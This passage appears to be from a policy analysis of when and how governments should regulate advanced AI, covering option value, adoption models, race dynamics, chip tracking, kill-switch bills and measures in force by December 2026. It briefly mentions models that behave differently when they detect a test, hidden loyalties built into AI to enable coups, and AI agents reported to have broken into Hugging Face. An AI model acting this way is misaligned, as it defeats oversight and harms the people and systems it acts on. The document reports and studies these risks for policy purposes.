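Acting now costs 10, so it is better than waiting only if *q* is more than 8/18, or about 44%. A government that thinks there is a one in three chance that the rule will become impossible to adopt should still wait, even though it would adopt the rule if it had to choose today.

The government may do better by spending 1 on a measure that keeps the rule possible for the year, such as a register of where large stocks of AI chips are. The total expected cost would then be 1 + 2, or 3. This is lower than the cost of plain waiting once *q* exceeds 1/18, or about 6%, and lower than the cost of acting now whatever *q* is. Even if the measure only cut *q* from 60% to 30%, the total would be 8.4, compared with 10 for acting now and 12.8 for waiting.

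The thresholds depend on the other figures. In each row of this table, only the stated figures differ from the original example.

| Change to the example | Acting now beats waiting if *q* exceeds | The measure beats waiting if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 6% |
| The danger has a 10% chance of being real | Never | 11% |
| The danger has a 50% chance of being real | 11% | 2% |
| The rule costs 5 | 21% | 5% |
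| The rule costs 15 | 71% | 6% |
| The harm is 1,000 | 4% | 0.5% |
| The harm is 1,000 and the danger has a 2% chance of being real | 49% | 5% |

The last row has nearly the same thresholds as the first because the expected harm is 20 in both. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing a huge disaster may therefore support the same policy as someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of causing a moderate one. The cheap measure has a threshold of 11% or less in every row, so it needs much less agreement about the danger than an immediate rule does.

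Two of the assumptions favour opposite sides. The first, that a rule written today works perfectly, favours acting now. If today's rule would prevent only 80% of the harm, while next year's would prevent all of it, acting now costs 14 and is better than waiting only if *q* exceeds 67%. If today's rule would prevent only half, acting now is never better. The second, that a year's wait is certain to reveal the truth, favours waiting. If there is only an even chance of learning anything, the threshold for acting now falls from 44% to 29%. If there is no chance, even a small risk of losing the option is enough to justify acting now.

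*q* also differs greatly between policies. A parliament that postpones liability rules for household robots can almost certainly pass them later, so their *q* is close to zero. A limit on training could become much harder to enforce within a few years as algorithms improve, so its *q* is larger, and it may reach 100% without warning. An argument for limiting training early therefore doesn't automatically apply to liability rules.

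### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

A government also has to decide how quickly people should start using a new technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a mathematical model of this decision for any technology that spreads through the whole economy and may turn out to have very harmful uses.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. A disaster may occur, after which the new technology does damage in every sector that uses it. Only some of these sectors can switch back. Schools, in their example, may be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology is, because more capable AI writes better disinformation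 as well as better reports.

Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

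*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the expected loss. *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is, and *η* the chance that the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain the loss if it can't, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. *δ* is the damage as a multiple of that production. *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates with the old and the new technology.

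Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4% a year and the old technology's growth at 2%. They let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output, and assumed that half the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back. Under these assumptions, the best pace of adoption would bring the new technology to every sector in about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

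A more productive technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage grows along with its productivity. Losses that start at 1 a year and grow by 2.6% annually have a present value of about 71, but if they grow by 3.8% the present value is 500. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. A ten-year delay reduces the discounted value of the new technology's output by about 13% at the lower growth rate and 2% at the higher one.

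By the formula above, faster growth means that dangerous sectors should wait longer but the safest should switch sooner. The safest should switch after about 9 years at the higher growth rate and about 18 at the lower, since they gain more from the faster technology and risk little extra damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner where the damage is smaller than the sector's output.

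Companies left to themselves will usually adopt a new technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation can be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform may be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be among the last. A uniform tax slows adoption but can't correct this order. A government could correct it by letting low-risk sectors choose freely and barring the others until the technology has a longer record.

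The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and the chosen inputs make the losses from waiting look small. The model assumes the two technologies start out equally productive, so at first a sector loses nothing by waiting. If AI already does a job much better than the old method, that sector should switch sooner. The 20% chance of disaster is the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser misuse. The model also requires growth to stay below the 4% discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future is infinite. It can't assess an intelligence explosion that fits a century of progress into a decade. The reasoning about irreversible damage that grows with ability still applies.

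### Learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for a forest, which can be studied without being cut down, but it is much less clear that anyone can find out how AI tutors affect children without children using them.

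Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that faster adoption can be better when regulators discover harms only through use, because it brings the benefits sooner and also reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they see a problem. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside real markets.

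Gans is right about many ordinary harms, but his argument justifies only as much use as it takes to learn about them. A city can find out whether delivery robots block wheelchairs by allowing fifty robots in one district, and allowing two thousand would teach it little more. His argument is weaker where the first failure does most of the damage. If a model helps someone make a weapon, people learn too late that it was dangerous.

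Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a procedure between these cases. A regulator first decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or must go through a restricted trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They prefer this to taxing companies for expected harm because companies have different beliefs about how dangerous their systems are, and a regulator can't observe those beliefs. An optimistic company would pay the tax and release its system too early.

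### Britain's long wait

The United Kingdom shows how a decision to wait for evidence can be repeated for a decade. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) begins its account in October 2016, when a House of Commons committee worried about bias in AI but judged that more study should come before regulation. In 2018, a House of Lords committee thought existing rules were sufficient and considered the real risks far more mundane than superintelligence. In a 2022 paper, the government asked regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones.

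In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the British government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful systems but had not delivered it when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill.

This doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake. A law from 2016 would probably have dealt with the systems of that year, which had little in common with chatbots. The institute was also much like the cheap measure in the worked example, since it gave officials staff who could test models before regulation was needed. But nobody in 2016 said what finding would be enough to act on. Option value is a reason to wait for specific information, and a committee that doesn't say what information it needs can keep delaying by asking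 for another study.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that governments specify in advance which model abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger independent reviews or suspensions. Officials would also review all their rules every three or six months. Xavier presents the framework as a synthesis of earlier work and hasn't tested it. Its main difficulty is measurement, because the triggers depend on accurate tests and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

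### Rules that outlive the hurry

Urgency has drawbacks that the worked example leaves out. A rule written in haste may last, especially if companies have paid to comply with it and want their competitors to have to comply too. In 1865, for example, the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of steam engines on public roads, carrying a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for heavy machines, but it later applied to motor cars too, and Parliament didn't free light vehicles from such restrictions until 1896. There were few cars to hold back before the 1890s, so the damage is easy to exaggerate.

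Expiry dates and regular reviews reduce this drawback, but someone has to carry out the reviews. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned 29 European specialists in AI policy over two rounds in 2024 (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). The specialists broadly agreed that whether regulation stays useful as technology changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry. If they are right, a government that spends all its effort on passing a law before a deadline neglects the implementation and enforcement that will most affect whether the law stays useful.

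### Who gains power from an emergency?

Parliaments are slow because they debate, hear objections and publish drafts. If a deadline seems too near for that, people tend to turn to a president or minister who can act alone. Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the declaration, and it was still in force after more than forty years. American law makes such declarations expire after a year unless the president renews them, so the expiry date is a weak limit on a president who wants to keep the powers.

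An executive can use the same argument to prevent regulation. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mention an executive order in which President Trump sought to override state AI laws in the name of national competitiveness. Urgency about a rival's progress gave him a reason to bypass state legislatures, much as urgency about a danger could.

Safety rules may also benefit established companies. A safety test that costs $5 million takes 0.05% of a company's yearly revenue if it earns $10 billion, and half if it earns $10 million. Critics of licensing therefore suspect that large AI companies ask for it to hold back smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but the test may still be necessary, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. A government can exempt models below a certain level of ability, or pay for the tests itself. Both policies take time to design,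 which is another reason to prepare before an emergency.

### Present harms and future ones

In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected people whom AI was already harming, such as exploited workers and those whose data companies had taken. They wanted to hold companies accountable for their current practices.

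Several specialists on Ojanen and colleagues' panel also worried more about the near and medium term than about existential risk. When asked about risks to democratic societies, they were most concerned about concentration of power (55%), followed by disinformation (46%) and discrimination by algorithms (41%).

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. These headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did.

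This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing, but weaker evidence about governments, because a legislature has a fixed number of days and a regulator has a fixed number of staff. Six engineers who spend a year testing whether models can help people make weapons can't also check hiring software. But staff who can inspect a company's models and compel it to hand over documents are useful against discrimination today and may be useful against greater dangers later.

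### When the date passes

People who give a date also risk their credibility. This argument has already come up in climate policy. After a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, campaigners often said that the world had twelve years left to act. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues replied in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019) that a fixed deadline could produce cynicism and bad emergency measures, and that the panel's scientists should publicly challenge talk of deadlines. Each fraction of a degree of warming does more damage, so action is still worthwhile after any given year.

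Stronger language may not even win support. Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart (2021) varied the words in news stories about climate change and found that "crisis" and "emergency" made little difference to readers' support for policy, while "emergency" made the story slightly less credible to them. The study tested word choice on a familiar subject, so it doesn't show how voters would react to a closing date for an option in AI policy, either before or after the date had passed.

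Forecasters can protect themselves by giving probabilities. Someone who says there is a 20% chance of AGI in 2027 expects to reach 2028 without it, and hasn't made a mistake if that happens. But journalists repeat the year more readily than the percentage, and *AI 2027* makes this more likely by putting the year in its title. A government that wants to keep public support would do better to explain what it is paying for. If it says it is paying for inspectors in case they are needed, that explanation still makes sense even if they never find anything dangerous.

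### The same deadline as a reason to race

The possibility that AGI could arrive in three years and could decide who holds power leads some people to conclude that governments should slow AI development, and others that their own country should speed it up. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the second conclusion in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argue that calling AI development a race can help to start one, encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They want researchers and officials to present AI as a field in which countries can gain from cooperating.

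At least one earlier race began with a false belief. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still greatly expanded its own force.

The race argument has since become a common objection to regulation. In 2021 an official American commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the country wasn't prepared to compete in AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it also advised caution about regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford on how fear of losing a "tech war" with China supports claims that stricter rules would weaken the United States. Ojanen and colleagues, drawing on later work by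 Ó hÉigeartaigh, question the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, and note that leading AI companies often use race rhetoric to limit oversight.

Supporters of racing can reply that the competition exists whatever people call it, and that a country that slows down alone may only give a rival the lead. This is a serious reply, because changing the vocabulary in the United States would not stop a Chinese programme. But the argument also requires that developing the technology first brings a lasting advantage and that the winner will control what it has built.

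The second claim can matter more than a country's place in the race. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of being first, and there is a 10% chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Each then has a 45% chance of winning and keeping control. If one country hurries and cuts corners, its chance of being first may rise to 60%, but the winner's chance of losing control may rise to 25%. The hurrying country's chance of winning and keeping control is then 0.6 × 0.75, which is still 45%, while its rival's falls to 30% and the chance that neither controls the result more than doubles. If hurrying added less risk, it would improve the country's chance of winning and keeping control. The case for racing therefore depends on how much safety a country gives up for each month it gains, which a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't show.

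## Which institutions and rules are proposed, and how have they fared?

A government that fears running out of time can try to delay the date when a policy option closes, or shorten the time its institutions need to act. Slowing AI development would delay nearly all of these closing dates. Tracking AI chips preserves one option, limiting training later, while a standing power to suspend a dangerous model could cut the time needed to act from years to days. Other proposals are meant to stop a small group from using AI to take control, and these sometimes conflict with the rest.

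### Slowing development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison lists Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Reece (2026) quotes their reason, that society "may need the option to buy time". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked for neither a stop nor a pause. Their request resembles the measure in the earlier worked example that keeps a rule possible without adopting it.

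They turned to the government because any company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose a country gains 3 points a month if both it and its rival go slowly, 1 if both race, 5 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. In any single month, the country gains more by racing than by going slowly, whichever its rival chooses.

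In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the United States and China would face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation afterwards. He also thinks the leaders of both countries would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since they have the most to lose from upheaval.

How well this works depends on how quickly each side can catch the other cheating. Let *δ* be the chance that the contest continues from one month to the next, and suppose that cheating stays hidden for *k* months, after which both countries race. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good as cheating if

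3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *δ*ᵏ, or *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/2

If the contest has a 10% chance of ending each month, the agreement holds as long as cheating is detected within six months. If the chance is 30%, cheating has to be detected within one month. A prize for the winner, which the example leaves out, would shorten these times. So an agreement to go slowly is hardest to keep when AI is advancing fastest, which is when people would most want it.

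MacAskill expects spies to detect a rival's acceleration fairly easily, but he concedes that laws against software improvements would be hard to enforce. Power stations and chip factories are easier to see, so he suggests that countries could agree to limit how many they build each year. This would slow an industrial explosion even if it did little about software. He also suggests that one country or alliance could get so far ahead that it could pause without losing its lead. That avoids the prisoner's dilemma, but it could also produce a single extremely powerful government.

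Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026): outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

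Companies have a harder time coordinating on pace by themselves, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of that law, has warned companies against using safety arguments to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Amodei's fears may still be sincere, but an agreement among the market leaders to slow down would look much the same whether they were protecting the public or their profits, so a public authority would have to supervise it.

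Supporters of a halt want to ban superintelligence rather than slow its development. More than 50,000 people signed a call by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, to prohibit its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

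The first proposal's ban could be permanent, because scientists might never reach a consensus on safety. The second might cause only a short delay, because Congress could create an agency within a year without AI becoming any safer. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research, which METR thinks some models already have.

The main objection to both is that a ban in one country doesn't bind its rivals, and a worldwide ban would need the inspections that Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept today. A long halt would also delay any good AI might do for people alive now.

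### Keeping the option of restraint

Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation, none of which would itself limit AI development.

1. Governments would find existing stockpiles of AI chips and require new chips to report their location. A chip that couldn't prove where it was would stop working.
2. They would keep the manufacture of advanced chips in few hands, mainly by controlling exports of the machines that make them.
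3. They would pay for research on devices that can tell whether a chip is training a model or only running one.
4. They would require AI companies to report what their models can do, any serious incidents and the chips they own. Inspectors might work permanently at the companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants.
5. The United States and China would begin to exchange information, for example on where their large data centres are.

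If governments didn't trust the monitoring devices, they might have to enforce a limit on training by switching off all their chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the harmless use of existing models. Barnett says such devices have hardly advanced beyond prototypes, and they would have to withstand attack by a state.

Barnett describes the costs of these measures as relatively small. That is plausible for research and reporting, but less so for his suggestion that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards renting computing power from large data centres. This would make chips easier to count, but universities and start-ups would depend on a few companies, some of them competitors, and whoever controls those data centres would gain power.

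MacAskill, by contrast, proposes that democratic allies of the United States, such as Germany and Japan, build factories for the most advanced chips, so that no single country holds all the power after superintelligence. Inspectors would have more factories to monitor, but spreading production is compatible with inspection if the new factories are in countries that would accept it, which is Barnett's minimum condition for exporting chipmaking machines. Strict export controls, however, also give China a reason to develop its own machines, and if it succeeds, the supply chain will no longer be concentrated.

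MacAskill proposes explicitly temporary commitments for decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well. Every major new law or institution would end after a set period unless people renewed it. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

MacAskill's more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought them into force in 1973. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join a project that the United States dominated. MacAskill thinks interim agreements might also suit an international AGI project, the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space.

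Nine years may be far too long for AI. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a set amount of computation. If the limit were 20 years' worth at today's rate, and computation grew 4.5-fold a year, as it has for training leading models, the law would expire after about 2.3 years.

An expiry date can also help a company that opposes a safety rule, because blocking a rule's renewal is usually easier than getting it repealed. The Intelsat countries avoided this problem because their interim agreements stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what applies if nobody agrees on a successor, and that choice may matter more than the expiry date.

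### Making institutions faster

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a wise talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Most proposals for speeding up these institutions involve doing the slow work of legislation in advance, so that officials can act quickly when they need to.

Two proposed US laws would give the government a standing power to halt AI systems. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in the House of Representatives in 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

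The US government already has some power of this kind through its export controls. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with them, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Officials thus held back some of the industry's most advanced products without a new law. They were less successful at telling companies what to expect. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting that August meant to end confusion about how the government would regulate advanced models.

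How a standing power is used depends on who holds it. A secretary who opposes regulation won't use it, and one who wants to punish a company might use it too readily. A shutdown order also has little effect on copies that people have already downloaded. Finally, it is hard to prove that a catastrophe is "imminent" when evidence is scarce. A company could argue in court that none was, and it might be impossible to prove otherwise in time.

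Rules can also take effect automatically once a model or the industry crosses a measurable threshold. For example, MacAskill suggests that limits on claiming resources in space could apply only after an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Countries may accept such a rule more easily before it restricts them. Like Xavier's triggers, it depends on accurate measurement, and the companies hold most of the data.

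Embedded evaluators are supposed to get those data sooner. Because they work inside a company, they can see a model months before its release and how much it is speeding up research. METR tried this for eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it was there at the company's invitation, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published findings. An inspector at an American nuclear power plant, by contrast, works for the government, which can order the plant to close. The promises of Anthropic and OpenAI will be worth much more if evaluators can publish, or report to officials, what the companies would prefer to keep quiet.

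Some members of Congress want to change how Congress handles AI. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a single Senate committee to coordinate work on AI, which is now spread over several, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen wants a committee for both chambers, and faster votes on bills with broad support in committee. Some Democrats who expect to lead existing committees worry that another panel would complicate work they have already begun. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House chairs lobbied against a similar idea to protect their own authority.

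### Keeping power out of a few hands

To seize a country today, a ruler needs soldiers, police and civil servants to obey, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. MacAskill describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle, drawing on *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Somebody could openly build AI systems loyal to one leader instead of an institution. A programmer or an executive could secretly build in such a loyalty so that tests don't find it. Or a small group could get exclusive use of AI that plans strategy, breaks into computers or designs weapons far better than anyone else's.

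The proposed remedies would recreate the old obstacle to coups. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and even a company's senior executives would not have unrestricted access to them. More than one branch of government would oversee military AI, and the armed forces would buy it from several suppliers.

If each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of supplying a system with a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three systems have one is 0.1%. But the chance that at least one does is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. Buying from three is therefore safer only if the honest systems can stop a disloyal one.

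A rule that AI must obey the law is more promising, but a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a coup when two people claim to be the lawful president. If the AI decides, it holds much of the power that the rule was meant to keep from any one person. An AI could at least refuse the kind of plainly illegal orders that many past coups have depended on, such as orders to arrest members of parliament before a vote.

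This aim can conflict with speed. A secretary who can shut down any AI system within hours could shut down the opposition's systems during an election. MacAskill also favours having superintelligence built by several countries together, or by one country where power is widely distributed. Either would probably make decisions more slowly than a single company or president.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

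Far fewer measures are in force than proposals exist, and some of the most publicised are voluntary.

| Measure | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with six companies | No | First deadlines at the end of December |
| US export rule on AI chips | Yes | In effect since 19 November |
| Three chip bills in the US defence package | If passed | Agreed by committee leaders, not yet law |
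| California's law on advanced AI models | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Agreed in September; no confirmation that the channel works |
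| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | No | Created in August 2025 |

Six companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. The title is misleading, because the accord concerns the models that companies make now. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that President Trump ordered officials on the same day to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

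The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check the monitoring. An outside auditor would then check the monitoring and the internal team's work, and an independent committee of each company's board would review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

On 3 December the companies promised to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they keep to these dates, the standards will exist four months after the signing, while the European Union's duties for high-risk systems will have taken more than six and a half years. The accord is faster because nobody had to draft penalties or set up an authority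 to impose them, but their absence also means that a company can ignore it.

The administration has kept other possibilities open. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies. On 4 October, Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", which is considering how existing liability laws apply to these companies. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

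Binding American rules on the most advanced models come mainly from the states. California's law applies its main duties to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employee whistleblowers. A modest review clause requires state officials to recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois law covers discrimination against workers and job applicants, which is a present harm, and has little to do with the pace of development.

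None of these state laws limits how capable a model may be. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that must publish such a plan, and almost nothing for the largest. But the laws may survive the argument in Washington, because the new Congress is much less likely to override them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

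The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can test the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million in California. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so the rule can partly keep up with better algorithms. Of the powers now in force, these come closest to a standing power designed for AI, although they can't stop a company from training a model elsewhere.

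The United States has been more willing to restrict chips than finished models, which are harder to recall. The rule of 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the same rule rescinded one from January 2025, which the government had already stopped enforcing, and that this removed a control on the export of model weights.

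Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include three bills in the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of very advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to include a way to track their location or check stocks.

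These bills resemble Barnett's advice on tracking and concentration, but their sponsors want to keep China behind. The bills wouldn't track chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are. If the Chinese government resents them, it may be less willing to exchange information. They could also fail to pass. In 2025 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, led a lobbying campaign with White House support that got a similar measure removed from the defence package.

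In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

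Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. An oral understanding that one side describes more fully than the other is a weak commitment, but the talks begin the diplomacy that Barnett and MacAskill both want.

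The UN's two bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, are even weaker constraints because neither can give orders. The panel's 40 members summarise evidence about AI once a year, and the dialogue gives all governments a place to discuss it. The General Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could help countries that can't afford to test models themselves, and later negotiations may be easier if governments have already accepted its account of the facts.

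### September 2026 as a test of Kingdon's theory

Kingdon expects a measure to pass when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. In September 2026 the problem had rarely been more visible. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the industry's leaders were warning about their own products. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei, 2026), published the same day as Amodei's essay, called for a special session of Congress and a body that could quickly shut down dangerous models.

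Congress returned two days later for a short session before the November elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately". Some House Democrats asked Republican Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Johnson replied that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that after a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

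By 16 September the window for passing a law before the election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The House left to campaign, while the Senate stayed until the end of the month. By then, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Kingdon's theory fits this well. There was a problem, and the FRONTIER Act had been available as a proposal since June. But the president opposed binding rules, Republicans were divided, and many Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber of Congress. Even the proposal was less ready than it looked, because the parties disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws.

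The fit proves little, though, because almost any failure can be blamed on unfavourable politics afterwards. A change in the politics is a better test, and one came on 3 November, when the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. A month later Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced models. This doesn't refute Kingdon, because the new members don't take their seats until January and the president is the same.

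The Democrats' election victory gave them more power but weakened the bipartisan agreement behind the FRONTIER Act. In November Trahan rewrote the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws and would require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not accepted the changes, and she was prepared to go on without him.

The chip bills did advance. They had existed for months, members of both parties wanted to be tough on China, and the bills could be attached to the defence package, which Congress passes every year. If they become law, they could be an example of Kingdon's policy window.

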